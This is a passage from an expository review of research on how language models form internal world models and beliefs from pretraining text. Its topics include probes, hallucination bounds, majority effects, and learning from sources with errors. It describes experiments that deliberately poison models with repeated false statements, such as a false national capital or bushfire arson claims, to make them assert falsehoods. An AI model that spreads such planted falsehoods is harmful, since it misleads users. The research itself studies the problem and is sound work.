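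Jin and Rinard also tested whether the probe, rather than the network, was working out what the commands meant. If the network held only a list of the commands, a new probe should be able to learn a different set of meanings equally well. Probes trained on alternative meanings scored lower, which suggests that the network's activity was already organized around the real ones. The network also handled programs shorter than any in its training data, so it can't have been recalling stored states for those.

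The paper's claim that the network represents states the program has not yet reached has less support. Given the robot's exact current state, simply predicting that it will not change scores 83.9 percent one command ahead and 75.6 percent two commands ahead. The best probe scored 79.2 and 77.3 percent, so it did better only at two commands ahead, by 1.7 points.

Developers can also put the missing states into the text. An execution trace lists the values of a program's variables after each line has run. If a program sets x to 3, doubles it and subtracts 1, an ordinary file contains only those instructions, while the trace also gives the values 3, 6 and 5. A model trained on the file benefits from working out the 6 only if something later depends on it, whereas a model trained on the trace has to predict the 6 itself. Meta trained its Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter language model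 released in 2025, partly on traces of Python programs. Training on traces teaches what programs do more directly, but it can't show whether a model would discover states that nobody wrote down.

### Maps and dates inside ordinary language models

Othello-GPT and the Karel network each learned from a single kind of record, whereas Meta trained its Llama 2 models on general text. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for similar structure in Llama 2. They gave the models news headlines and the names of places, historical figures and artworks, then trained linear probes to predict a latitude and longitude or a date from the models' activations. The probes also worked on names they had not been trained on, so the models hold something like a rough map and a timeline.

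Llama 2 could have pieced this map together from scattered remarks about journeys and neighbouring towns, or learned it from the many web pages that list coordinates. The probe results fit both explanations. Either way, the map ultimately comes from surveyors' measurements. The experiment didn't include a comparison with places whose location most writers get wrong.

### Planets without gravity

A probe shows that a network contains certain information, but not how the network would use it on a new task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving a trained network a few examples of a new task and seeing how it extended them to other cases. They argued that a network that had learned the state behind its training data should extend the examples in ways that depend on that state.

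Their main experiment repeats an episode in astronomy. In the 17th century Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses and could predict them almost perfectly. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that grows with the two masses and falls with the square of the distance between them, and the same law also applies to much else. The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws and wrote each as a list of positions at regular intervals. They trained a 109-million-parameter network to predict the next position, and its forecasts accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in systems it had not seen.

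They then trained the network further to state the force on a planet, using the true forces at 1 percent of the points in our own solar system. Its answers for the remaining points were poor. In a larger test with 10,000 solar systems, they used a program that searches for the formula that best fits the network's answers. It found a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples. In one, the force appeared to depend on the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass. The same program recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that had received the masses, positions and velocities directly.

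The network had to give the force on a planet, which depends on the planet's mass, but its training text contained little information about that mass. A planet's mass hardly affects its own path and shows up only as a slight wobble in its star. The text recorded positions in steps of about 0.014 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the sun), and even Jupiter moves the sun by only about 0.005. This doesn't explain the whole failure, because distance from the star was visible in every record and three of the five formulas leave it out.

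Othello gave a similar result. Vafa and colleagues assigned each board position a random label of 0 or 1, gave a trained network a few labelled games, and checked whether it gave the same label to different move sequences that lead to the same position. A trained network of the same type as Othello-GPT scored 0.703, where 1 is perfect, and an untrained network scored 0.708. On a second measure, whether different positions tend to get different labels, the trained network scored 0.624 and the untrained one 0.843. Training improved four other network designs on the first measure but also made them worse on the second.

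These results are compatible with the editing experiment, which showed that Othello-GPT computes a board and uses it to find legal moves. But a later learner that starts from such a network doesn't automatically build on that board. This matters in practice because, in the same study, networks that scored better on these measures also learned new tasks better, such as stating which player has more discs.

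### How a shortcut predicts well

The Earth is the simplest example of how a model can predict orbits well without the underlying law. In half of the simulated records, successive positions are six months apart, so a planet with a one-year orbit would appear alternately at two points on opposite sides of its star. Repeating the position before last would then predict its path perfectly, without any masses or forces. Other planets have longer patterns, but the orbits in these simulations never change, because the researchers left out the pull of one planet on another. Once a planet has completed a few circuits, a good fit to the curve so far is enough to predict its next position.

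*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) supports this explanation, reporting that networks trained on planetary motion learned a Kepler-like model when they were given a long stretch of the orbit, and a Newton-like one only when they were given two positions at a time. Two positions give a planet's location and velocity, which Newton's laws need, but are too few to fit a curve. Changing how the coordinates were encoded was not enough on its own to produce the Newton-like model. Language models are trained on long contexts, which often contain a pattern to continue, so the same incentive probably applies to much of their training text.

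Vafa and colleagues' simplest test shows another kind of shortcut. A walker on a line of five positions can step left, step right or stay, but can't step left from the first position or right from the last. The text lists only the steps. Positions two, three and four allow the same three steps, so a model doesn't need to tell them apart to predict the next token. The difference matters only later, when the walker reaches an end.

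Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, did worse on this test than networks that process text by updating a running summary. One possible reason is that the summary has to distinguish position two from position three, or the model will later miss the end of the line. A transformer can look back over the whole list at every step and work out only what the next token requires.

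In Othello, different boards often permit the same moves. When the researchers trained a network to write out the full board, it frequently got some discs wrong but produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. They concluded that networks often recover only "enough of" the board to find the legal moves. Similarly, a model trained on the hospital table might group together illnesses that lead to the same temperatures and length of stay, even if their causes differ and a doctor would treat them differently.

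### Entries that no rule supplies

Othello-GPT could handle games it had never seen because the same rules apply to all of them. Many records have no such rules. In a football league table, a club's points follow from its wins and draws, but no rule determines how many matches the club won in 1974. A model has to memorize that number from its training text, and knowledge of football helps only a little.

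Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, showed that a model will get some of these entries wrong even if every statement in its training data is true. In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with about 600 billion parameters, to give Adam Kalai's birthday only if it knew it. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

For example, suppose that a collection contains 1,000 birthday statements, all correct, and that 200 of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. A standard statistical estimate is that about 20 percent of further statements from the same source would concern people who don't appear in the collection. A model that matches the source must therefore make about 20 percent of its own birthday statements about such people. It has no information about their dates, so its best option is to spread its probability evenly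 over 365 days, at a loss of about 8.5 bits per date. A date it writes for one of them will be wrong 364 times in 365, so about a fifth of its birthday statements will be false.

The paper's general proof compares two tasks. Suppose that someone uses a model to sort statements into valid and invalid, by checking whether it gives each one more than a certain probability. Half of the statements are real and half are random errors. Then

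share of errors the model writes ≥ 2 × (share it sorts wrongly) − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements, E is the number of possible errors, and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities match the training data. For birthdays, V/E is only 1/364. If the dates follow no pattern and the model never saw them, it sorts almost half of the statements wrongly, so nearly everything it writes about them is false.

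This form of the result doesn't constrain the onion question, which has one right answer and one wrong one. V/E is then 1, and since the share sorted wrongly can't be much more than half, the lower limit falls to zero. The paper covers questions with few possible answers separately.

A model could avoid all such errors by always writing "I don't know", or by reciting its training text word for word. But neither model would predict new text well, which is what pretraining rewards. Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't, because most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Guessing a birthday then has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while leaving the answer blank has none.

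A model trained on perfectly accurate grounded text can thus still have to guess. It guesses less when a rule connects the entries, or when the text often repeats the entries that no rule connects. Most records contain both kinds of entry. In the hospital table, thousands of rows share the usual course of a fever, but no shared pattern predicts that a particular patient slipped on the stairs on day three.

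### What falling loss on code can show

Loss is an average over all these kinds of token, so we can't tell from a fall in loss which kinds a model has learned to predict. The figures OpenAI published with Pachocki's proposal have this limitation. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that such figures are average losses calculated with natural logarithms rather than in bits. The fall of 0.156 a year since February 2026 therefore means that the typical probability of the correct token has been growing by about 17 percent a year, compared with about 2 percent a year before that.

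Some of that gain may come from a better grasp of what programs do. If a function adds up the prices in an order, a model that follows the calculation can predict which variable comes next. But programmers also have habits, such as whether they call a temporary value "tmp" or "temp", and how they word their comments. A model that has learned the habits of OpenAI's programmers will predict the company's code better, even if it understands programs no better. The published averages don't separate the two effects.

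Jin and Rinard's experiment shows that average prediction accuracy can be a loose guide to understanding. In the last quarter of training, their network's predictions of the test programs kept improving at about the same rate as before, while the share of its own programs that worked rose from 25 percent to more than 90 percent. The orbit network shows that a model can also predict very accurately without having learned a usable law.

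Loss also doesn't reflect what happens after pretraining. The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar losses. It concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training and from models that reason at length before they answer. It also notes that OpenAI's test set is small and that the company changed how it splits text into tokens between the two models, which can shift the figures.

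In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published a similar curve for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. He values loss as a research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but notes that it doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows.

*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, 2026) estimates how much a model's loss leaves out. Among open-weight models whose base models had the same loss, scores on a broad index of benchmarks still rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best open-weight models. The estimate has a wide margin, from 35 to 75 percent, but was similar whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages or a mixture. He says the result may not apply to the leading laboratories' own models.

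A program's text, unlike its output, depends on what the programmer thought the code would do. When a file contains a bug, the loss therefore rewards a model for predicting the faulty line, just as it rewards predicting the promised cure on the onion page.

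## What models learn from text that contains errors

One buggy program has little effect on what a model learns about programming, because many other files do the same job correctly. Errors matter more when a large share of the writers on a question get it wrong. What the model learns then depends heavily on whether the errors are independent, differing from source to source with no common pattern, or shared, with many sources making the same mistake.

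### When more sources help and when they hurt

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published a theorem about how often a majority vote settles a yes-or-no question correctly. Suppose that each of n voters is right with probability p and that their mistakes are independent. For an odd number of voters,

P(majority right) = sum over all k > n/2 of C(n,k) × p^k × (1−p)^(n−k)

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. With three voters who are each right 60 percent of the time, all three are right in 21.6 percent of cases and exactly two in 43.2 percent, so the majority is right 64.8 percent of the time.

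| Number of sources | Majority right if each source is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each source is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 15 | 79% | 21% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Adding more sources makes the majority nearly certain to be right if most sources are right, but less likely to be right if most are wrong. In the second case, a single source chosen at random is more likely to be right than the majority of all 101.

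The right-hand column depends on the question having only two answers, so that all the mistaken sources give the same wrong answer. Suppose instead that there are ten wrong answers and the mistaken sources are spread evenly among them. Out of 101 sources that are each right 40 percent of the time, about 40 give the correct answer and about 6 give each wrong one. The correct answer nearly always gets the most votes, even though most sources are wrong.

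Copying can make the majority no more reliable than a single writer, even when most writers would be right on their own. Suppose many writers would each be right 60 percent of the time working independently, but a share c of them instead repeat one popular page. If the page is wrong, only (1−c) × 60 percent of the writers are right, which is less than half once c exceeds one sixth. Beyond that point the majority is right only when the page is. If the page is also right 60 percent of the time, so is the majority, however many writers there are.

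Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that Condorcet's independence assumption requires the state of the world to be the latest common cause of all the votes. Jurors don't meet this condition because they all see the same evidence, and a convincing forged document can mislead all of them. *Jury Theorems*, a survey by Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021), covers later theorems with more realistic assumptions, including some in which even very large groups remain fallible.

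### How a model counts its sources

When nothing in the text tells the sources apart, as in the onion example, a language model's best forecast gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the statements, rather than putting all the probability on the most common one. If 60 percent of the statements are correct, answers sampled with those probabilities will be right 60 percent of the time, and more text of the same kind won't improve on that. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves a general form of this result. If every source is equally likely to answer any given question, a model that reproduces their mixture never does better than the best source.

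The program gives the majority answer more often when it favours the model's most likely outputs. It usually does this through a setting called temperature, T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 100 percent. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. If a correct answer has a probability of 60 percent against a single wrong answer, it rises to 69 percent at a temperature of 0.5 and 98 percent at 0.1. At zero, known as greedy decoding, the program always takes the most likely token. Lowering the temperature reduces accuracy just as much when the correct answer is in the minority. If the correct answer instead starts at 40 percent, it falls to 31 percent at 0.5 and about 2 percent at 0.1.

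Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess. They trained networks of 50 million parameters on games from the website Lichess between players below a chosen rating. With the temperature close to zero, networks trained only on games between players rated up to 1000 or up to 1300 played at around 1500. Most of the gain came from large improvements in a few positions, which fits the idea that weak players blunder in different positions, so choosing the most likely move avoids the blunders.

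A network trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. In positions that came up often, players in that larger group chose less varied moves on average, which the researchers suggest is why the gain disappeared. They reason that a player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who adds random mistakes, but that a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player with random mistakes in the same way.

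In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did a similar experiment with facts. They invented a world of fictional people, countries and other entities, and simulated experts who each knew a fixed share of its facts. For each remaining fact, an expert believed a randomly chosen alternative of the same type, such as the wrong country. The researchers trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on text written by these experts. When 100 experts each had 20 percent of the facts right, the model completed over 80 percent of the facts correctly under greedy decoding. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts.

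Abreu and colleagues grant that a majority vote can fail because non-experts often share the same misconceptions. They propose that a model can still do well if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose five specialists are right about onions 95 percent of the time and 95 other people are right 20 percent of the time. If the specialists write 10 pages each and the others write one each, 46 percent of the pages are right. If the specialists write 20 pages each, 58 percent are right, and the most likely answer changes from wrong to right even though no one's beliefs have changed.

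In the experiment, models reached nearly perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1 or 10 percent of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they rarely wrote outside their fields. But the experts' false beliefs were still random replacements, so the experiment did not directly test a misconception that everyone shares.

### Right and wrong mathematics in one corpus

A model could also prefer correct answers more than their frequency would explain, perhaps because they follow rules that are easy to learn. Krestnikov (2026) looked for such a preference in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training transformers from scratch on mathematics problems that each appear with both a correct and an incorrect solution. One problem asks for a simpler form of 3 × (2x + 5) − 4x, which is 2x + 15. In one version of the training text, errors are random, so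 a faulty step might lead to 2x + 11. In the other, called coherent, the incorrect solutions to every problem of a type follow the same false rule, such as multiplying only the first term in a bracket, which gives 2x + 5.

Comparing the probability of the correct solution with that of a single incorrect one can make a model that merely copies frequencies appear to prefer the truth. Suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of 50 percent and spreads the other 50 percent evenly over ten possible random errors. The correct answer is then ten times as probable as any single error, although the model has no preference between right and wrong. Krestnikov therefore divided the correct answer's probability by the total probability of the correct answer and every false answer that his error generator could produce. On this measure, the model in the example scores exactly 50 percent.

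When the errors in the text were random, the correct answer's share was 59.0 percent in networks of 86 million parameters. It was 59.4 percent on a second collection, in which each problem appears only once, solved either correctly or incorrectly. Comparing the correct answer only with the error that appeared in the text would have given 77.6 percent, greatly overstating the advantage. When the errors followed a single coherent false rule, the correct answer had no advantage. Its share on the main collections was between 43.5 and 48.8 percent, and Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50 percent to the false answers being slightly shorter.

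The smaller networks, with 3.5 to 26 million parameters, had shares below 50 percent on the main collection even when the errors were random. That doesn't mean they preferred mistakes, because small networks give some probability to false answers they have never seen. When trained only on correct solutions, a network with 3.5 million parameters scored 64.1 percent, compared with 99.7 percent for one with 86 million.

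Krestnikov then varied how predictable the errors were. Each wrong answer to a multiplication was the right answer plus a number from a fixed table with ten entries. If the entry depended on the last digit of one of the numbers in the problem, a network could learn which error to expect. For example, if a last digit of 3 meant "add 6", 14 × 23 would come out as 328 instead of 322. In other versions, the entry depended on two or three digits, which is harder to learn. When it depended on all the numbers in the problem and came from a longer list of errors, no network learned the pattern.

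| False answers in the training text | Correct answer's share in models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters |
|---|---|
| None | 96.4–99.0% |
| Random | 54.5–56.8% |
| Chosen from all the numbers in the problem | 53.2–56.1% |
| One false rule for every problem | 49.3–50.7% |
| Chosen from two or three digits (two smaller sizes only) | 47.6–49.2% |
| Chosen from one digit | 43.1–44.7% |

The bottom row is the only one well below 50 percent, but it doesn't show that the networks had come to believe the false pattern. At 474 million parameters, they still gave roughly 43 percent of the probability to the correct answer, 24 percent to the wrong answer that the pattern predicts, and 32 percent to other wrong answers. Krestnikov points out that the networks might just have been less sure of the correct answer. He could not check because he had kept the ratios of probabilities and deleted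 the networks.

### The claims Krestnikov withdrew

Krestnikov's first abstract, from March 2026, made stronger claims, and copies of it are still online. It reported that models extract the correct answer from random errors with an accuracy that rises from 65 to 85 percent as models get larger, and that their preference follows how compressible the errors are. The current version, from November 2026, withdraws the claims that the preference grows as the false system becomes more complicated to describe, that coherent errors push the correct answer below chance, and that the effect is present at every model size.

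The first of these claims failed because it relied on pairwise comparison. In one experiment, Krestnikov increased the number of false rules in the text from two to ten. The share of pairs in which the model preferred the correct answer rose from 79 to 90 percent, which looked like a growing preference for truth. But the correct answer's share of the probability, measured against all the false answers together, fell from 47.8 to 38.7 percent. The pairwise share rose because the extra rules divided the false answers' probability into smaller parts.

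Greedy decoding picks the most likely output, so a correct answer can be chosen with far less than half of the probability if the rest is scattered among different wrong answers. At 86 million parameters, models trained on text with random errors solved 52.8 percent of new problems under greedy decoding, compared with 35.5 percent for models trained on text whose errors followed a coherent false rule.

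### How often a false rule appears

When the false answers are coherent, models favor whichever system is more frequent in the text. Krestnikov varied the proportions in networks of 3.5 million parameters and measured how often they gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one. They did so in 53 percent of pairs when the proportions were equal, 72 percent when the false rule filled 60 percent of the text, and 90 percent when it filled 80 percent. A model that always favored the more frequent answer would prefer the false one in every pair once it passed half of the text, so these small networks followed frequency less consistently.

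Random errors in the same proportion did much less damage. With 80 percent of the text wrong, the correct answer won 64 percent of pairs against random errors (in a single training run) and 10 percent against the coherent rule. Krestnikov also trained networks with 86 million parameters on text with four random errors for every correct solution. They gave the correct answer 36 percent of the probability, while copying the frequencies in the text would have given it 20 percent.

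The evidence is limited to experiments by one author, Krestnikov, whose largest network has about 3 billion parameters and was trained for less than one full pass over its text. Almost all of the tests use formal mathematics, where a program can list the possible errors. When he replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs, a consistent replacement again gained or lost little against the truth, but he could not list enough of the random replacements to interpret the half of the test that used them. He makes no claims about commercial models.

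### False statements in larger models

In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) continued training four pretrained models on biographies of 2,000 fictional people. Half of the people had two biographies that disagreed on one fact, such as the university they attended. For comparison, they also trained copies of the models without the contradictory biographies. Both versions grew more certain of an answer from layer to layer until the final few layers. There, the models trained on contradictions became uncertain again and gave substantial probability to competing answers, while the others continued toward a single answer.

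*Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) similarly argues that pretraining raises the probability of every answer in the text without summarizing the disagreement. In one of its examples, pages from 2020 name Boris Johnson as the British prime minister and pages from 2022 name Rishi Sunak. Both were correct at the time, but a model that ignores dates treats them as competing answers.

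Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, created a pure shared error by training eight existing models further on text that included false statements about the capitals of several countries. The models had 0.5 to 48 billion parameters, and the text repeated each false statement, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", 1,000 times. In direct comparisons afterward, the models preferred the false capital to the true one in 95.8 to 100 percent of cases. The true capitals must have appeared many times in the pretraining data, but later training on unanimously false statements was enough to reverse the answer.

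A second test showed that the true fact had not vanished. In a guessing game, a model answered seven yes-or-no questions of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?", and a fixed rule turned its answers into a choice among eight cities. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, preferred the false capital in 99.4 percent of direct comparisons, but its answers led to that capital in only 2.8 percent of games. After the same amount of training on true statements, its answers led to the false capital in 1.1 percent of games. Across the eight models, training on false statements raised choices of the false capital by 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. It also lowered overall accuracy by 3.3 to 26.4 points, partly because the rule can pick a third city when some answers fit the true capital and others fit the false one.

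Tian and Rizoiu also used a real case. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook users posted that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. According to the police, 183 people faced legal action over fires, and 24 of them were charged over fires they had allegedly lit on purpose. Tian and Rizoiu trained copies of one model on the posts, on corrected versions, or on neutral text, and then asked for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. Arson arrests were presented as fact in 15 of 36 answers from models trained on the posts, compared with 3 of 36 after the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Among models trained on the posts, the count ranged from 2 to 8 answers out of 12 across training runs. Some answers asserted the arrests but omitted the figure of 183.

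In both experiments the false text came late and in concentrated form, whereas a web collection mixes folklore with corrections from the start. In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) searched public pretraining data for documents that support or refute 12 disputed medical claims, such as the supposed link between vaccines and autism. They found that a noticeable share of the documents supported the claims, and that models trained on such collections could repeat them. Several of the models had also been post-trained, which may have suppressed some of the false claims.

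How often a fact appears in pretraining data doesn't fully determine whether a model learns it. *Rewriting History* (2025) added or removed pretraining documents about particular facts and found a consistent effect on whether models learned them. But some models failed to learn a fact after the researchers added documents about it, and others learned a fact after the researchers removed the relevant documents.

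### Folklore and faulty thermometers

Errors about folk remedies are hard for a model to overcome. Whether onions in the socks cure a fever is a yes-or-no question, so everyone who gets it wrong gives the same answer, and writers copy the remedy from one another. If 80 percent of the text endorses onions and nothing in it helps the model discount those pages, greedy decoding will produce the same answer, and training on ten times as much text of the same kind will make the model more confident in it.

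Most measurement noise, by contrast, averages out. If each reading of a patient's temperature is off by about 0.3 degrees in a random direction, the average of 100 independent readings is typically off by only 0.03 degrees. A model therefore learns the usual course of a fever nearly correctly. Noise unrelated to the subject may do even less harm. *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (2025) reports that models trained with added random noise predicted scientific papers and Wikipedia text better than models trained without it.

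Averaging many readings does not remove an instrument's systematic bias. If one manufacturer's thermometers all read 0.4 degrees too high, the average of a million readings is still 0.4 degrees too high, and the loss rewards a model for expecting the inflated numbers. Grounded text can therefore contain a shared error, and as with copied folklore, the number of entries is a poor measure of the evidence. If ten manufacturers' thermometers have independent biases of about 0.4 degrees each, averaging across all ten leaves an error of about 0.13 degrees, and further readings from the same instruments hardly reduce it.

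*REALM* (2026) presents a method for training models on labels from unreliable people. It estimates how reliable each person is and gives more weight to labels from the more reliable ones. The method's advantage over ordinary training was smallest when each person's mistakes followed a fixed offset, like those of a badly calibrated thermometer, because consistent mistakes make it somewhat harder to tell how unreliable a person is.

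A systematic error is easier to detect when other text depends on the same quantity. Krestnikov tested this by adding steps to his problems that checked a result against a different branch of mathematics, where the coherent false rule didn't fit. Networks then preferred the correct answer in 71 percent of pairs at 3.5 million parameters and 60 percent at 86 million, compared with 47 and 51 percent without the checks. He measured only pairs here, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Other text provides this kind of check on a biased thermometer whenever a hospital also uses another brand, or a doctor prescribes by the reading and records what happened next. Pages that recommend onions for a fever rarely record whether the fever had gone by morning.

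## How models learn which statements to believe

A model can do better than favoring the most frequent statements if something in the text distinguishes good sources from bad ones, and most real pages have such signs. A trial report has a methods section and a table of patients, while a remedies page has cheerful advice. A source cue is a feature of a text, such as its style, format or origin, that indicates how its statements relate to other text. Developers don't have to label source cues, because using them lowers the model's loss.

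In the earlier onion example, where a tenth of the statements were trial records, a model that can't tell the sources apart assigns "no" a probability of 27.5 percent, for an average loss of 0.85 bits. A model that recognises the source can assign "no" 95 percent in records and 20 percent in folk statements, lowering the average loss to 0.68 bits. Training rewards this improvement even though the model has learned only how two kinds of writer talk.

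A plain question about onions has no methods section or recipe around it to indicate which forecast applies. To give the answer the trials support, a model must also have learned to give the better source more weight.

### True statements near other true statements

Pages that get one thing right probably get other things right. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, call this the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. If a page has called the moon landing a hoax, a model can predict the next sentence better by assigning more probability to false statements.

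They tested the idea on artificial data. Each example has a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute, such as "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct. Otherwise the program that writes the data picks both at random, so a wrong first attribute means the second is random too.

In the main experiment ρ was 99 percent and there were 512 possible attributes. Suppose that a model has memorized the correct attributes but ignores whether the first one in an example was right. It should give the correct second attribute about 99 percent and spread the last 1 percent over the whole list. Its loss on that attribute is then 0.015 bits in a true example and 15.6 bits in a false one. A model that checks the first attribute has almost no loss in a true example. In a false one it spreads its probability evenly, for a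 loss of 9 bits. Averaged over all examples, the check saves about 0.08 bits. With a very long list of attributes, the average saving is

H(ρ) = ρ log2(1/ρ) + (1−ρ) log2(1/(1−ρ))

which reaches its maximum of 1 bit when half of the examples are true.

A transformer with a single layer learned the task in two phases. Within the first 1,000 batches (a batch is the group of examples used for one parameter update), it memorized the correct attributes and gave them nearly 100 percent probability, even after a false statement. A linear probe could separate true examples from false ones only after about 7,500 batches, or a million examples. At roughly the same time, the network began to lower its probability for the correct attribute after a false statement. This order makes sense because a network can't detect a false statement before it has stored the right answer. Memorizing also saves up to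 9 bits in nearly every example, far more than checking whether the statement is true. The second phase came later when false examples were rarer, and never came when every example was true.

The network checks a statement by computing the attribute it memorized for the subject and subtracting the attribute given in the text. If the two match, they cancel. Otherwise, both remain in the network's internal activity, which also contains its prediction for the second attribute. The next step rescales this activity to a fixed size, so the more that remains from the subtraction, the less confident the prediction.

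Ravfogel and colleagues saw the same two phases in small transformers they trained on pairs of English sentences, one type of fact at a time. They also tested Meta's pretrained Llama 3 8B. It assigned the correct word in a factual sentence about 4.5 times less probability after two false sentences than after true ones.

There is less evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text. It comes from about 71,000 mentions of events in 2,913 news articles, which annotators had labelled as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1 percent were false, and two mentions from one article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. But these labels record whether an event happened according to the article. "The mayor did not resign" contains an event labelled false, though the sentence may be accurate, so the figure doesn't measure how mistakes cluster.

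In the artificial data, "true" also means only that an attribute is the usual one for its subject, and the errors are random. The usual answer to the onion question is wrong. A network that had memorized that answer would treat a page that rejects onions as a mismatch and predict more errors from that page.

The page's other statements can outweigh the mismatch. Suppose trial writers, who produce a tenth of the pages, get well-known facts right 95 percent of the time, and folk writers get them right 60 percent of the time. If a page states six well-known facts correctly, the chance that a trial writer wrote it is 64 percent, and the predicted chance that the writer will answer "no" about onions rises from 27.5 to 68 percent. If one of the six is wrong, the predicted chance of a "no" is 29 percent. A model can therefore use subjects that most writers get right to identify the minority who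 are right about onions, although it is still predicting what the writer will claim.

### An earlier account based on groups of writers

The hypothesis builds on *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023). The paper suggests that truthful writers share features, such as a formal style, which let a model represent them as one group, called a persona. If the model places a text in the truthful group, it can predict accurate statements even on subjects that the writer never covered in the training data.

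Their first evidence came from testing Alpaca, an early assistant, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite misconceptions. They fine-tuned the model, or trained it further, on a small set of correct answers to some of the questions. The share of truthful answers to the remaining questions rose from 39 to 74 percent according to a grading program and from 32 to 58 percent according to the researchers' own grading. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered the share to 10 percent by the program's grading. Because the training answers concerned facts unrelated to the remaining questions, Joshi and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had moved the model toward the truthful group without teaching it new facts.

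Part of the gain may come from the model saying "no" more often, since many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption and "no" is often the right answer, as the researchers acknowledge. On a different set of 83 misconceptions, the share of truthful answers rose only from 54 to 59 percent, which is within the margin of error. A linear probe could predict from the question alone whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful, but not very well. It had an F1 score of about 65 percent, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms.

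An experiment with arithmetic tests the idea more directly. Invented writers used invented operators, each with a true and a false meaning, so that applying one to 3 and 2 might give 5 or 1. In the training data, one writer used three operators, mostly correctly, and never used the fourth. When other writers in the data were truthful about all four, the network predicted that this writer would be right about the fourth too. When the others were each right about only some operators, the network predicted a wrong answer, because the writer with the most similar record was wrong about the fourth.

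The second arrangement resembles a world of specialists, like the simulated experts of Abreu and colleagues, where a writer's accuracy on one subject is a poor guide to accuracy on another. Doctors and gardeners are probably somewhere in between, since a careful writer tends to be careful about most subjects but still picks up folklore outside her own field.

### Definitions with a reliable or an unreliable tag

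In these experiments a network predicts what a given writer will say, which is different from learning from a new page. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024), Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested whether a source's past reliability changes how much a network learns from that source's later statements. They fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on text about famous people whose names they had replaced with random aliases.

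Some documents were definitions, which linked an alias to a person, and others were questions and answers about the aliases. One definition might link "xyz" to Cleopatra, while a separate document contained the question of what xyz did and the answer "queen". Every definition began with one of two tags, each a meaningless string of six characters. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers about the same alias, while those with the unreliable tag never did. For example, an unreliable definition might link "abc" to Socrates when the answers about abc described someone who had lived in the United Kingdom.

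In a second stage, the network learned definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, and saw no questions about them. All the new definitions were correct. Afterward, it answered questions about the new aliases more accurately when their definitions had carried the reliable tag, although nothing in the second stage rewarded this difference. The loss on the two kinds of definition was practically identical, so the network had learned to reproduce both equally well but used those with the reliable tag more in its answers. The gap in accuracy was small but consistent over 20 runs with fresh random strings. It first became noticeable at about a billion parameters and grew with model size.

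The researchers then weakened the link between tag and accuracy in the first stage. When each tag appeared equally often with accurate and inaccurate definitions, it had no effect. When the link held 95 percent of the time, the tag affected the network's answers more than whether a particular definition agreed with its questions. The network could therefore accept a false statement from a usually reliable source or ignore a true one from a usually unreliable source.

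When the researchers asked the network directly for the name behind an alias, the gap between the two tags was wider. But definitions with a third tag, which the network had never seen before the second stage, did better than definitions with the reliable tag, and this remains unexplained. The reliable tag came out ahead when the network learned everything in a single stage. On the direct question, the two-stage experiment shows that the network gave less weight to a bad source than to a good one, but not that it favored the good source over an unknown one.

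Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the effect arises while the network is storing a definition. After the first stage, they computed the adjustment that would make a new definition more probable and the adjustment that would make the matching answers more probable. The two adjustments were more similar in direction for definitions with the reliable tag, so learning such a definition also made its answers more probable. The researchers don't know what produces this alignment. They used only toy data, and say the next step is a test on the kind of text real models learn from.

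### Marks on useful text

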